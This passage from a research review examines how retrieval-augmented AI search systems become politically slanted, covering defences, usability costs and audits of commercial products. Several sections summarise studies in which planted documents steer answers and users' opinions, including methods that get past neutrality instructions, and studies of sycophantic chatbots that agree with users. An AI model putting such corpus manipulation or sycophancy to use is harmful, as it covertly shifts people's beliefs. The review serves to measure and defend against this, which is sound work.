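The reported shares average this figure over the 42 topics. The 294 documents added at the highest level made up only about 0.6% of the whole pool. They did not overwhelm the other side either. If the original 30 documents were evenly split, the topic would now have 22 supporting and 15 opposing documents, for an average stance of +0.19.

The answers leaned further than that because the retriever retrieved the added documents more often than their share of the pool would predict. At the highest level, the generator's five documents included an average of 1.74 additions (35%) with the supporting pool and 1.42 (28%) with the opposing pool. If the remaining documents roughly cancelled out, the five had an average stance of about +0.35 or −0.28, close to the scores of the generator's answers. The retriever therefore seems to have amplified the imbalance, and the generator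 mostly reproduced it.

This may be because a model wrote the added documents. *Epistemic Bias Injection* (Wu and Saxena, 2025) cites earlier research suggesting that embedding-based retrievers tend to favour model-written text. The added documents were also unusually uniform in length, at 45 to 82 words each, while the ProCon documents ran to as many as 361. Slanted pages written by people might have a weaker effect.

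Even so, an outsider can affect answers without making the document pool nearly as one-sided as those in the 2024 experiment. Seven documents per topic were enough to make the answers clearly favor one side.

### What one opposing document can do

Triedman and Shmatikov (2025), in *MillStone*, tested nine models, including GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4, without a retriever. They put human-written arguments from ProCon directly into the prompts and made the models choose between two positions. The arguments were all on one side, split three to one, or evenly balanced. Five models answered on all 107 issues, and the other four on the ten most divisive.

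The models generally moved toward whichever side had more arguments. When Claude 3.5 Haiku was asked whether to take down historic statues, its answers split evenly if it had no arguments to read. It favoured removal every time when all the arguments were for it, and 93% of the time when they were three to one in favour. It opposed removal 97% of the time when all the arguments were against it, but only 59% of the time when they were three to one against.

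A single dissenting argument sometimes reversed the result. Given only arguments against the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 US health insurance law, Llama 3.1 405B opposed the law in every trial. When one argument in favour was added, it did so in only 6.7% of trials. For eight of the nine models, a single argument moved answers by more than 50 percentage points on at least one issue.

These are extreme cases, and the models date from 2024 and 2025. On some issues the models' answers did not change, and on a few they shifted away from the side the documents supported. Llama 3.1 8B's answers became 12 points more favourable to banning TikTok when it was given only arguments against a ban. But the results suggest that removing every document on one side can have a much larger effect than removing most of them, because even one remaining document may change the answer. They also give a reason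 to expect that an operator could correct a biased answer by swapping one or two documents.

### Reselecting five documents by stance

The defence that Yang and colleagues propose sits between the retriever and the generator. The retriever ranks 50 documents for each question, and a small language model labels the top 20 as supporting, opposing or neutral. This model correctly labelled 90.5% of the added documents in a test on topics it had not seen in training.

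The system then selects five documents for the generator by a fixed quota: the two highest-ranked supporting documents, the two highest-ranked opposing ones and the highest-ranked neutral one. If a category has too few documents, the system looks for more down to rank 50. It fills any places still empty with the highest-ranked remaining documents, whatever their stance. The generator's prompt includes a warning that the documents may be unbalanced and an instruction to weigh the strongest evidence on each side.

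In this invented example, supporting documents dominate the top of the ranking:

| Rank | Stance | Ordinary system | With the quota |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | Supporting | Used | Used |
| **2** | Supporting | Used | Used |
| **3** | Supporting | Used | |
| **4** | Neutral | Used | Used |
| **5** | Supporting | Used | |
| **6** | Opposing | | Used |
| **7** | Supporting | | |
| **8** | Opposing | | Used |

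The average stance of the five documents falls from +0.8 to 0. The system does not need to identify which documents an outsider added. Some of these may well remain, but they can fill at most the two places allotted to their side.

The quota fails when documents with a required stance are missing. For one question about over-the-counter birth control, the top 20 contained 11 supporting documents and 9 opposing ones, and the classifier found no neutral document in the top 50. The system filled the last place with a third supporting document, and the answer supported over-the-counter sales with or without the defence. Such shortfalls affected 10 of 420 cases, all on two topics.

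They would be routine in a pool like the 2024 experiment's supporting one, which held no opposing documents. The system could fill only three of its five places by quota, and the other two would go to the highest-ranked documents, probably more supporting ones. The method can restore a side that the retriever has overlooked only if the operator has left that side's documents in the pool.

Misread documents are a more common problem. On a question about electronic voting machines, two documents supported the machines by harshly attacking online voting, and the classifier labelled them as opposing. The generator received one neutral document and four supporting ones, all of them additions. Without the defence, it would have received three additions. At the highest level, at least one of the five selected documents was misread for 31% of questions in the supporting pool and 23% in the opposing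 pool.

Despite these failures, the full defence kept the stance score within 0.034 of zero at all four levels in both directions. The improvement was statistically significant at the three higher levels but not at the lowest, where there was less bias to remove. Running on a graphics processor, the classifier took about 1.5% as long as writing an answer. The defence did not appear to harm answer quality.

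The average stance score can reveal a system that favours one side across many questions, but it cannot show that any particular answer is balanced. If half the answers argued only for a proposition and half only against it, the average would be zero, although no user would have read both sides.

### Balancing the documents compared with instructing the generator

To separate the two parts of the defence, the researchers ran each one alone at the two highest levels. The table shows the resulting stance scores:

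| Documents added | Share | No defence | Quota only | Instruction only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Supporting** | 14.4% | +0.297 | +0.053 | +0.167 | −0.005 |
| **Supporting** | 18.9% | +0.373 | +0.153 | +0.256 | +0.024 |
| **Opposing** | 14.4% | −0.234 | +0.048 | −0.215 | −0.034 |
| **Opposing** | 18.9% | −0.325 | +0.038 | −0.291 | +0.019 |

The quota alone moved the score 0.186 to 0.287 closer to zero, while the instruction alone moved it only 0.019 to 0.130 closer. In three of the four rows, using both reduced the bias by about the sum of the separate reductions. In the fourth, that sum was larger than the original bias, so the two could not both have their full effect.

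The instruction helped much more against supporting documents (0.130 and 0.117) than against opposing ones (0.019 and 0.034), possibly because the generator leans slightly toward "yes". With the quota alone, its answers still leaned toward support in every row. If the generator does lean this way, an instruction that makes it more cautious would remove some of its own lean along with the effect of supporting documents, but would do less against opposing ones. Triedman and Shmatikov found a similar tendency in models given no arguments. All five models tested on the full set of issues favoured the "pro" position on 58% to 79% of them. The wording of the questions or the model that labelled the answers could also be responsible, and Yang and colleagues leave the cause to future work.

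An instruction to be fair is harder to follow with one-sided documents than an instruction to take a side is with balanced ones. To be fair, the generator here had to correct for missing arguments while using only the documents provided. A generator told to favour one side of a balanced set already has the arguments it needs, and can emphasise some and play down the rest. This result therefore does not show that instructions in general matter less than documents.

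The possible size of the effect also differs. An instruction to be fair can at most remove the existing bias, which never exceeded 0.373 in these tests. An instruction to take sides starts near zero and could in principle push the score to +1 or −1, so the table doesn't rule out an effect several times that of the fair instruction. The table does show that an operator who wants to correct a one-sided pool should start with the documents.

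### Other generators and other ways of choosing documents

The researchers repeated the test at the highest level with four other generators:

| Generator | Supporting added, no defence | Supporting added, full defence | Opposing added, no defence | Opposing added, full defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **DeepSeek-V4-Pro** | +0.370 | +0.063 | −0.424 | −0.034 |
| **Gemma-4-31B** | +0.318 | +0.045 | −0.095 | +0.019 |
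| **Kimi-K2.6** | +0.435 | +0.053 | −0.353 | −0.005 |
| **Llama-4-Maverick-17B** | +0.495 | +0.058 | −0.314 | +0.043 |

The added documents moved the scores of all four models, and the defence moved them back each time. The gap between a model's two undefended scores, which shows how strongly it follows the documents, is about 0.8 for DeepSeek, Kimi and Llama but 0.41 for Gemma. Older Gemma models also responded least to the retriever's political leaning, so this resistance may persist across Gemma versions. Gemma had the most refused or blocked answers, up to 18 of 210, which could distort its scores somewhat.

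The researchers compared the protection from the quota with that from drawing five documents at random from the top 20, and from maximal marginal relevance, which seeks variety by penalising documents that resemble those already chosen. None of these runs included the instruction to be fair.

| How the system chose five documents | Added supporting documents among them | Score | Added opposing documents among them | Score |
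|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Highest-ranked five** | 1.74 | +0.373 | 1.42 | −0.325 |
| **Random five of the top 20** | 1.27 | +0.330 | 1.15 | −0.234 |
| **Maximal marginal relevance** | 1.05 | +0.197 | 0.90 | −0.148 |
| **Stance quota** | 1.18 | +0.153 | 0.99 | +0.038 |

Maximal marginal relevance selected the fewest added documents, but its answers leaned more than the quota's. The difference was clear in the opposing pool but could be due to chance in the supporting one. Excluding an added document does not help much if another from the same side replaces it. Selecting for variety alone does not guarantee places for the other side, but the quota does whenever suitable documents exist.

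A fixed quota treats every question as if it had two sides that deserve equal space, a drawback these tests were not designed to reveal. For a question such as whether the HPV vaccine is safe for adolescents, it would reserve two of the five places for opponents, however weak their evidence. An operator would need some way to decide which questions are contested, and that decision could also introduce bias. Even equal numbers of documents do not ensure neutral answers, as *Can RAG-Based QA Stay Neutral?* showed.

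The evidence for the quota also comes from English questions, a single retriever and a pool in which most relevant documents clearly took a side. Ordinary web pages often mix arguments, which would make them harder to classify.

### Why fact-checking misses one-sided truth

Fact-checkers examine one claim at a time, so their checks don't reveal whether a collection of documents is one-sided. Ten documents may all correctly report that a health programme cost more than its planners expected, but together they mislead the reader if none mentions what the programme achieved.

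Wu and Saxena tested this with an automated fact-checker that compares each sentence with Wikipedia. It reached no verdict on about 70% of sentences, both in ordinary passages and in accurate but slanted ones written by a model. Of the rest, it confirmed 63% of those from ordinary passages, 73% from passages slanted one way, and 79% from passages slanted the other way. A filter that rejected low-scoring passages would therefore tend to remove ordinary passages before slanted ones.

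The checker makes mistakes, and a sentence that is correct in context can look wrong in isolation, so the low figure for ordinary passages does not mean that more than a third of their claims were false. The slanted passages probably scored higher because the researchers had told the model to be accurate, and it used facts that are easy to confirm.

Other common filters have similar weaknesses. Some look for unnatural writing, but the manipulated documents in *Topic-FlipRAG* (2025), a study of how outsiders can shift answers, were about as fluent as the originals. Duplicate filters would not have caught the documents added in Yang and colleagues' experiment, because no two were nearly identical. Favoring the view that most documents share could make the problem worse, since an outsider can create a false majority by adding documents.

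Wu and Saxena propose a filter that detects slanted passages rather than false ones. For each question, it estimates how relevant each passage is and which way it leans. If the passages above some point in the relevance ranking lean differently from those below it, the filter discards the ones above. This catches passages planted by outsiders because they must rank highly and lean strongly to have much effect. The filter cut the bias in answers by a factor of 2.5 to 8.6, depending on the model and the set of questions.

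Even when nobody had manipulated the pool, the top five contained 56% of the relevant passages with the filter, compared with 64% without it. The filter also measures bias as a departure from what the pool contained before the outsider arrived. If the operator has made the whole pool one-sided, the filter will detect nothing, because the most relevant passages will lean the same way as the rest.

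### How far outsiders can shift the answers

Security researchers have tested how much people can influence a system by changing only some of its documents. *FlippedRAG* (2025) was an early study showing that such changes can alter the opinions in answers on controversial topics, even without access to the system's internal workings. Later studies extended the attack from single questions to whole topics, and two of them tested its effect on users.

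*Topic-FlipRAG* (2025) found that manipulated documents shifted answers by about 0.25 more than they varied without manipulation, on a scale from 0 (opposing) to 2 (supporting). The researchers then had 54 students use either a clean system or a manipulated one, and measured their opinions on a scale where 1 means strong support. On whether people should become vegetarian, opinion averaged 0.45 in the clean group and 0.61 in the group whose system favoured vegetarianism. On whether humans should colonise space, it averaged 0.76 with the clean system and 0.59 with one slanted against it.

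These gaps of 16 and 17 points on a 100-point scale are larger than the shifts in most of the earlier experiments with users. But each group had only 27 people, and they rated their opinions only after using the system, so part of these gaps may have existed from the start.

Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DiscourseFlip*, measured opinions before and after, and widened the target from one topic to the questions around it. For example, someone who wants to influence opinion about an AI bubble could target answers about Microsoft's shares or the dot-com crash. Across 40 topics and 5,843 questions, ten documents per topic shifted the answers to 27–33% of the questions with one retriever and 12–18% with two others.

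Some of those shifts were probably noise. In one comparison, an older method got its documents into the top five for fewer than 1% of questions, yet 4.5% of the answers still moved in the intended direction. A few percentage points of the newer method's results may therefore not be caused by its documents. This matters most for the two retrievers with the smaller effects.

The study's 81 students asked about Joe Biden and the basketball player LeBron James. In the group that used the manipulated system, 52% moved toward the intended side, with average shifts of 23% and 24% on the two topics. Opinions stayed fairly stable in the group that used the clean system. A third group had to look for manipulation. Only 22% identified Biden as the target, and 7% identified James. Most of the others blamed a different subject or thought the answers were normal.

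These two studies partly fill a gap left by the 2024 experiment, because they changed the documents, kept the generator's instructions neutral and measured the effect on people. The researchers designed the documents specifically to influence the system, so the studies don't isolate the effect of a one-sided pool. They also used small groups of students and only two topics each. Still, they make it unlikely that a system needs biased instructions to change its users' opinions.

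Instructions also offer limited protection against this kind of influence. When Gong and colleagues told the generator to stay neutral on the target topic, the manipulation still affected about 60% as many questions as it had without the instruction, and its average effect on the answers' stance was about 45% as large. Many of the affected questions were about neighbouring topics, which the instruction did not cover. Rewriting the retrieved documents in neutral language did little against manipulation that relied on facts and reasoning instead of loaded wording.

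Results from one laboratory system may not carry over to another. In *Confundo*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested the methods from *Topic-FlipRAG* and *FlippedRAG* (2025) on a system that splits documents into short passages, as most real ones do. With one of the two generators, 6% of answers were negative without manipulation and at most 10% with the older methods. Their own method, which anticipates the splitting, raised the figure to 60%. One method's failure therefore doesn't show that a system is safe. These percentages measure tone, and an answer can sound negative without opposing the proposition.

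Wu and Saxena found larger shifts on broad, open-ended controversies than on narrower questions, where it is hard to write something that is both accurate and far from the usual view. All three generators they tested shifted by similar amounts, although they were prompted to think critically about the passages.

Companies have a commercial reason to attempt something similar, since they want AI search products to cite their pages. *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation* (Li, Shao and colleagues, 2026) studied pages rewritten for this purpose with their facts unchanged. Its defence lowers such pages in the ranking and gives the generator advice on using sources. This cut the average success rate of the rewriting from 50% to 6%, while the system kept 94% of its use of ordinary evidence. The study measured whether pages gained influence, which a campaign group would also need, but not whether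 the answers took sides.

### One push, different effects on different users

An outsider who changes the pool pushes every user in the same direction. If a campaign group adds documents in favour of universal health care, the system becomes consonant for supporters and dissonant for opponents.

The effect may not be equally strong in both groups. In the 2024 experiment, a consonant system made people's questions much more one-sided, while a dissonant system hardly changed them. If that pattern holds for a biased pool, supporters would ask more questions that favour universal health care and retrieve still more documents supporting it, including the campaign's. Opponents would ask roughly the same questions as before. The added documents would then reach supporters more often as the conversation went on, even though the campaign had not targeted them. The two studies with students cannot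 test this because they report averages across people who already agreed with the target position and people who did not.

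## What a stronger or weaker bias costs in usefulness

An operator who slants a search system still needs people to use it. In pilot tests for the 2024 experiment, Sharma and colleagues found that a very strongly biased system stated opinions on the topic instead of answering people's questions, and users soon lost interest. The researchers then softened the instructions to keep some bias while still answering questions and keeping users engaged.

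The researchers published no measurements from the pilots, so outsiders can't tell how strong the bias was, how many people gave up or how quickly. The pilots show that there is a limit to how strong the bias can be, but not what that limit is or whether the bias or a clumsy instruction caused the trouble. A model told to defend a position at every turn may fail to answer a question about waiting times in Canada, while one told to answer first and then favour a side might not.

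The main experiment therefore tested a bias that the researchers had already adjusted to be tolerable. A cruder one might have influenced people less, because they would have stopped reading.

### How usable the final version was

On the measures that the researchers published, the softened systems were about as usable as the neutral one:

| Measure | Consonant | Neutral | Dissonant | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
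| **Gain in self-rated familiarity with the topic (five-point scale)** | 0.63 | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.35 |
| **Minutes spent on the whole study** | 21.15 | 19.61 | 21.15 | Not significant |
| **Queries per session** | 3.65 | 3.53 | 3.88 | 0.15 |

Bias is unlikely to have reduced self-rated learning by much. Rough 95% intervals, calculated from the published averages and standard deviations, run from 0.14 points below the neutral group's gain to 0.46 above it for the dissonant group, and from 0.09 below to 0.53 above for the consonant group. But participants rated how familiar they felt with the topic, and people can feel well informed after hearing only one side.

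Time spent and number of queries are weaker measures of usability. The study paid its participants and required at least three queries, so even a bored person would type three, and on average people typed only 0.5 to 0.9 more than that. The dissonant group typed the most, which could mean that disagreement interested them or that they had to keep asking to get what they wanted. The recorded time also includes the surveys and the essay. The researchers asked participants about their overall experience with the system, a more direct measure, but the paper doesn't report the results.

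*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) compared versions of an AI assistant that differed in how readily they agreed with people. Participants rated an "objective" version 0.64 points lower than the baseline for satisfaction, on a five-point scale, and 0.52 points lower for trust. Yet they exchanged slightly more messages with it (3.57 per discussion, compared with 3.38). The similar query counts in the 2024 study therefore don't rule out a real difference in satisfaction.

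### Why agreement may cost less than disagreement

Sharma and colleagues also asked participants whether the system was biased toward or against their attitude, and combined the two ratings into one score. A score of 3 means no perceived bias, and a higher score means perceived bias toward the participant's view. The averages were 3.28 for the consonant system, 3.05 for the neutral one and 2.64 for the dissonant one. The dissonant system's score differed significantly from the neutral system's (p = 0.001), but the consonant system's did not (p = 0.13).

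So users did not reliably tell the consonant system from the neutral one, although they may have noticed some difference. Without the paper's adjustments for other variables and multiple comparisons, a rough 95% interval for the difference in scores runs from 0.03 to 0.43 points. The dissonant system shifted the score more than the consonant one did (0.41 points versus 0.23), but that gap could easily be due to chance.

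*Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), a study of sycophantic chatbots, had a similar result. Its 24 participants worked on problems with a highly agreeable chatbot and a less agreeable one, without being told that the two differed. Most could not tell them apart. Five noticed slight differences but attributed them to things like formatting, tone or depth of explanation. One participant noticed that the less agreeable chatbot gave more warnings about mistakes, but thought their own prompts might be the reason.

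*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) examined what people wrote about their conversations with an AI. They described the AI as objective or unbiased in 7% of comments on the sycophantic version and 8% of comments on the other version. These figures are weak evidence because they count only people who chose to mention objectivity, but they don't suggest that agreement made the AI look less fair.

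Users can see disagreement, on the other hand, as a fault. A participant in *Invisible Saboteurs* rated a chatbot as unreliable because it had blamed overfitting (when a model fits its training data too closely) while the participant still thought the problem might lie elsewhere. People can judge an answer most easily by comparing it with what they already believe, so they may reject a correct answer that challenges their views and accept one that supports them but leaves out half the evidence.

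People also seem to like agreement for reasons other than usefulness. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people had short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, then chose the one they would most like to keep talking to. They chose the sycophantic one 54.6% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it were especially likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

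A consonant search system differs somewhat from a sycophantic chatbot because it slants the information on a topic and need not praise the user or accept a bad plan. The comparison is still reasonable, since both give users answers that agree with them.

Another, simpler explanation involves no psychology. People tend to ask about their own side, and a consonant system's document pool contains the documents they are asking for, while a dissonant system's pool lacks them. If a supporter of universal health care asks about its benefits, a system whose pool excludes supporting documents has to answer from neutral documents or turn to the drawbacks, which the user did not ask about. An opponent who asks about the drawbacks can get good answers from the same pool.

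A consonant bias can still do harm, but the user is less likely to notice it. A person who has read only the arguments for a policy may be satisfied and still have no answer to the first objection they meet. Disagreement can be useful in a way that satisfaction ratings don't capture. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), people talked to a chatbot before discussing the topic with another person. Those whose chatbot had opposed them tended to pay more attention to the quality of the other person's reasoning. An operator who tracks only satisfaction and repeat visits would notice the drawbacks of a dissonant bias but not those of a consonant one.

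### The cost of retraining the retriever

Laboratory studies measured the trade-off more directly, though without users. Kim and colleagues tested their retrained embedders on a small set of factual questions about Wikipedia articles, with Llama 8B writing the answers. The embedders' leaning changed before accuracy fell, so light retraining reversed the leaning with little loss of accuracy. Heavy retraining reduced accuracy considerably more.

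This order makes sense if many questions have almost equally relevant documents on both sides. Suppose the best liberal document for a question has a similarity score of 0.82 and the best conservative one scores 0.80. Adding 0.03 to conservative documents' scores puts the conservative one first, and the user still gets a relevant document. If the best conservative document scores only 0.60, the addition has to exceed 0.22, which would also rank conservative documents on other subjects above liberal ones that answer the question. The first part of a shift therefore reduces usefulness much less than the last part.

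The researchers also ran seven standard retrieval tests, such as finding research on Covid or answers to financial questions. They scored how relevant the top document was compared with the best one available, where 1 is perfect. The original embedder scored 0.526. The next table shows the scores of the embedders that brought each generator's political answers closest to balance. Its figures for the change in leaning are approximate and come from the balancing points in the paper.

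| Generator | Change in the embedder's leaning through retraining | Score after retraining | Score after tilting the questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemma 27B** | 0.21 | 0.526 | 0.506 |
| **Llama 405B** | 0.47 | 0.513 | 0.458 |
| **Llama 70B** | 0.54 | 0.503 | 0.458 |
| **Llama 8B** | 0.83 | 0.481 | 0.422 |
| **Gemma 9B** | 0.86 | 0.499 | 0.422 |
| **Mistral 7B** | 0.96 | 0.486 | 0.369 |

Larger changes in leaning generally reduce usefulness more, with losses ranging from nothing for Gemma 27B to about 9% of the original score for Llama 8B. If a generator follows its documents closely, an operator can balance its answers with little loss, because the retriever's leaning has to change less.

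The last column shows Kim and colleagues' other method, tilting the questions toward the word "republican". It was meant to produce the same balanced answers but lost between 4% and 30% of the original score. The loss was more than twice as large as with retraining for Llama 8B, and about five times as large for Llama 405B. Usefulness can therefore depend as much on how an operator introduces a bias as on how strong the bias is.

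These scores understate one kind of harm and may overstate another. A relevant but one-sided document gets a full score, so the tests can't detect that a user no longer sees the other side. Most of the tests are unrelated to politics, so they measure damage to ordinary searches. An operator could avoid much of that damage by using the slanted retriever only for contested questions, but would first have to identify them, a difficulty Kim and colleagues note for the tilting method.

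### Slanted facts and missing facts

*Can RAG-Based QA Stay Neutral?* measured the trade-off in the answers themselves. It introduced PoliFrameQA, a set of 1,907 questions, each with a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning news article. For each article, a language model wrote a short answer from that article alone, and another model split the answer into single facts. An automatic procedure then marked a fact as slanted, even if it was true, when only one side reported it and including it could sway a reader.

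The researchers gave a generator all three articles and checked which of these facts appeared in its answer. They used three measures:

coverage = unslanted reference facts in the answer / all unslanted reference facts

bias ratio = slanted reference facts in the answer / all facts in the answer

selective bias for one side = that side's slanted facts in the answer / all of that side's slanted facts

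Suppose the articles yield 20 unslanted facts and four slanted ones, two from the left and two from the right. A 16-fact answer contains 10 of the unslanted facts, one slanted fact from each side and four facts that match none of these 24. Its coverage is 10/20 = 50%, its bias ratio is 2/16 = 12.5%, and its selective bias is 1/2 = 50% for each side. A five-fact answer with four unslanted facts, no slanted ones and one that matches none of the 24 has a bias ratio of 0% but coverage of only 4/20 = 20%, so using the bias ratio alone would reward a system for leaving facts out.

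The researchers tried four ways to reduce the bias. Two added an instruction to the prompt. One instruction defined left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning reporting and asked for balanced coverage, and the other briefly asked for neutrality. The other two methods retrained the generator using pairs of answers, with the less biased answer in each pair marked as better. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) adjusts the generator to make the better answers more likely. Reinforcement learning first trains a second model to score answers, then trains the generator to produce answers that score highly.

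The table shows results on 500 questions. The last column is the coverage lost divided by the bias ratio removed, both in percentage points, so a higher number means more coverage lost for the same reduction in bias ratio.

| Model and method | Coverage | Bias ratio | Coverage lost per point of bias removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama 2 7B, unchanged** | 44.7% | 7.9% | |
| Instruction with definitions | 43.7% | 7.0% | 1.1 |
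| Instruction to be neutral | 43.7% | 6.7% | 0.8 |
| Reinforcement learning | 40.4% | 6.4% | 2.9 |
| DPO | 22.8% | 2.6% | 4.1 |
| **Qwen2 7B, unchanged** | 54.0% | 10.0% | |
| Instruction with definitions | 44.8% | 7.1% | 3.2 |
| Instruction to be neutral | 42.8% | 6.7% | 3.4 |
| DPO | 20.6% | 2.4% | 4.4 |

DPO removed the most bias, but it also reduced usefulness the most per point of bias removed. It cut coverage by about half in Llama and by more than 60% in Qwen. The training pairs help explain the drop. They rewarded answers for containing fewer slanted facts and gave no credit for coverage, so an answer could meet the standard by leaving out almost everything.

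The same instruction lowered coverage by 9 to 11 points in Qwen but by only about one point in Llama, which is within the margin of error of roughly two points. Because Llama's losses are so small, the ratios for its two instructions are very uncertain.

*Can RAG-Based QA Stay Neutral?* concludes that the methods lowered bias mainly by making the answers shorter. The published numbers don't fit that explanation well for DPO. Averaged over the three sides, Llama's selective bias rose from 53.6% to 60.3% after the training, so its answers apparently contained slightly more of the slanted facts than before. For the bias ratio to fall at the same time, those facts would have to be spread over far longer answers:

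(7.9 / 2.6) × (60.3 / 53.6) ≈ 3.4

An answer would need about 3.4 times as many facts. Llama's original answers averaged 125 words, so with the same number of facts per word, the new ones would exceed 400 words. But the paper's limit was 256 tokens, or roughly 190 words. Differences in how the scores are averaged over questions may explain part of this mismatch, but probably not all of it. The paper doesn't give the lengths of the trained models' answers, and those would help explain the rest.

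The fall in coverage is too large to be noise, but its effect on users depends on its cause. Users got less information if the answers became very short, but if the answers became long and included material that wasn't in the articles, users got claims the system had no source for, which is arguably worse.

Coverage is also an imperfect measure of usefulness. Qwen3 32B, a newer and larger model, covered only 35.0% of the reference facts, while Qwen2 7B covered 54.0% in answers of about the same length. The researchers think that newer models paraphrase and generalise more, so their facts match the list less often. Qwen3's lower score probably doesn't mean it is less useful. Comparing one model before and after a change is more reliable, though training might also change how much the model paraphrases.

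### The effect of balanced documents on answer quality

Yang and colleagues found no such loss. They compared answers with and without their defence, which reselects the documents by stance and tells the generator to weigh both sides. For this test they used the original pool, to which nobody had added one-sided documents. GPT-5.4 rated the answers to all 210 questions on five-point scales, without knowing which system had produced them:

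| Quality | Without the defence | With the defence | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Relevance** | 4.719 | 4.876 | +0.157 (0.081 to 0.233) |
| **Support from sources** | 4.805 | 4.786 | −0.019 (−0.133 to 0.090) |
| **Verifiable accuracy** | 4.790 | 4.757 | −0.033 (−0.138 to 0.067) |
| **Coverage of arguments** | 3.995 | 4.505 | +0.510 (0.343 to 0.690) |

The answers scored about half a point higher on coverage of the relevant arguments, with little change in accuracy. They didn't get much longer, since both versions of the prompt asked for three to five sentences. Two people who rated 50 pairs of answers also found better coverage, but their ratings showed gains of 0.35 and 0.43 points, compared with 0.74 in GPT-5.4's ratings of the same pairs. GPT-5.4's ratings therefore probably overstate the improvement.

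The defence made the answers fuller but hardly changed their average stance, which was +0.043 without it and +0.033 with it. The system had no clear overall lean to begin with, though the coverage ratings suggest that many individual answers were one-sided.

Some of the gain may have other causes. The answers without the defence came from an earlier run, and the researchers had no record of which version of Claude Opus 4.8 produced them. The instruction to weigh both sides could also have improved coverage by itself, because it is practically a request for more arguments. Yang and colleagues didn't rate the quality of the two parts separately.

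They also didn't rate quality when the pool was one-sided, which is when the defence has the most bias to counter. The only evidence on usefulness in that situation is the number of blocked or refused answers. Across the four other generators and both directions of bias, 41 of 1,680 answers were blocked or refused without the defence and 27 with it, and Gemma accounted for most of the difference. The defence therefore didn't make the generators noticeably less likely to answer, but these counts don't measure how good the answers were.

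The defence adds almost no delay on a graphics processor. On an ordinary processor, labelling 20 documents took 0.95 seconds, about a sixth of the time needed to write the answer, so users might notice the delay.

### Whether changing the documents costs less than changing the generator

These results suggest that an operator can shift the answers with less loss of usefulness by changing the documents than by forcing the generator. Light retraining of the retriever reduced accuracy only slightly, and balanced documents were associated with fuller answers, while DPO removed half or more of the coverage. In the 2024 pilots, Sharma and colleagues made the system usable again by softening the instructions.

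A plausible reason for such a difference is that when only the documents change, the generator's task is still just to answer the question. An instruction to promote a view adds a second, competing task, and a stronger instruction leaves less room for the answer. Training against slanted facts can have a similar effect, because the easiest way to do well in that training is to omit information.

But the comparison between studies is unfair. Kim and colleagues measured the relevance of the top document, *Can RAG-Based QA Stay Neutral?* counted matching facts, and Yang and colleagues collected quality ratings, and these measures can't be converted into one another. The models also differ. DPO harmed two small models from 2023 and 2024, whereas the balanced documents went to Claude Opus 4.8, which is far more capable and may be harmed less by any change.

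Comparisons within a single study avoid some of these problems, and their results are mixed. Tilting the questions in Kim and colleagues' study changed only the retrieved documents but lowered retrieval quality by up to 30%. The instructions in *Can RAG-Based QA Stay Neutral?* acted only on the generator and barely reduced Llama's usefulness. The first method was crude and the second mild, so a method's forcefulness may matter more than the component it acts on.

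*Can RAG-Based QA Stay Neutral?* also contains a rough test of both approaches on the same models and questions. To imitate real retrieval, the researchers added one passage from a web search to the three articles. Llama's bias ratio fell from 7.9% to 6.6%, about as much as with the instruction to be neutral, and its coverage rose slightly, from 44.7% to 45.5%. With Qwen, the extra passage lowered the bias ratio by 0.8 points and coverage by 3.6 points, while the instruction lowered them by 3.3 and 11.2 points. The instruction therefore reduced Qwen's coverage less per point of bias removed.

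Even this comparison favours the extra passage, because the list of slanted facts came only from the original three articles. Any slanted facts from the web passage therefore raised the total number of facts in the answer without counting as bias, which automatically lowered the bias ratio.

Yang and colleagues came closest to a proper test by running the document quota and the instruction separately, but they measured only the answers' stance. Those scores would not have shown whether the quota made the answers less relevant or the instruction made them vague.

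Another difficulty is that most of these studies tried to remove bias, while the 2024 pilots added it, and the two may not affect usefulness equally. Balancing a one-sided answer usually means adding arguments, which can make it more useful, but slanting a balanced answer means dropping or dismissing arguments, so the user loses something even if the prose stays fluent and every claim is accurate. Yang and colleagues' gain in coverage is therefore no reason to expect that an operator could slant the documents with as little loss of usefulness.

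A slanted pool makes the system less useful mainly when someone asks about the missing side, so an average quality score could also hide the loss. A test whose users all agree with the system could hide it too, because they would seldom ask the questions it cannot answer.

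## Audits of search products in use

Laboratory systems show what a biased retriever, document pool or instruction can do. Researchers audit commercial products for slanted answers by sending each product many questions and analysing the answers and sources it returns. These audits have found many one-sided answers, but few have tested whether a product adapts its answers to the user's existing beliefs.

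### One-sided answers to debate questions

In *DeepTRACE*, Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025) sent 168 debate questions from ProCon.org to nine public products and modes, with results as of 27 August 2025. GPT-5 labelled each statement in an answer as agreeing with the opinion in the question, disagreeing with it or neutral. An answer counted as one-sided unless it had at least one agreeing and one disagreeing statement. Most of the versions below used a "deep research" mode, in which the product searches repeatedly and writes a long report.

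| Product | One-sided answers | One-sided and very confident |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5 deep research** | 54.7% | 15.2% |
| **Perplexity deep research** | 63.1% | 5.6% |
| **You.com deep research** | 63.1% | 19.6% |
| **GPT-5 web search** | 69.7% | 16.4% |
| **Gemini deep research** | 80.1% | 11.2% |
| **Copilot Think Deeper** | 94.8% | 0.0% |

Perplexity's ordinary search mode gave one-sided answers to over 83% of the questions.

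The measure counts an answer as balanced if it has even one dissenting sentence, but it counts an answer with no statement for either side as one-sided. The second rule may have inflated the one-sidedness rates for Copilot and Gemini, whose answers averaged only about five and three relevant statements. More than half of GPT-5 deep research's answers to debate questions also lacked one of the sides, but a shortage of relevant statements does not explain this, since it averaged about 124 per answer across all the questions in the audit.

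A bigger problem is that the questions were leading. One was "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?" A product that lists the reasons is doing what the user asked, so these rates don't show how it would answer a neutral question.

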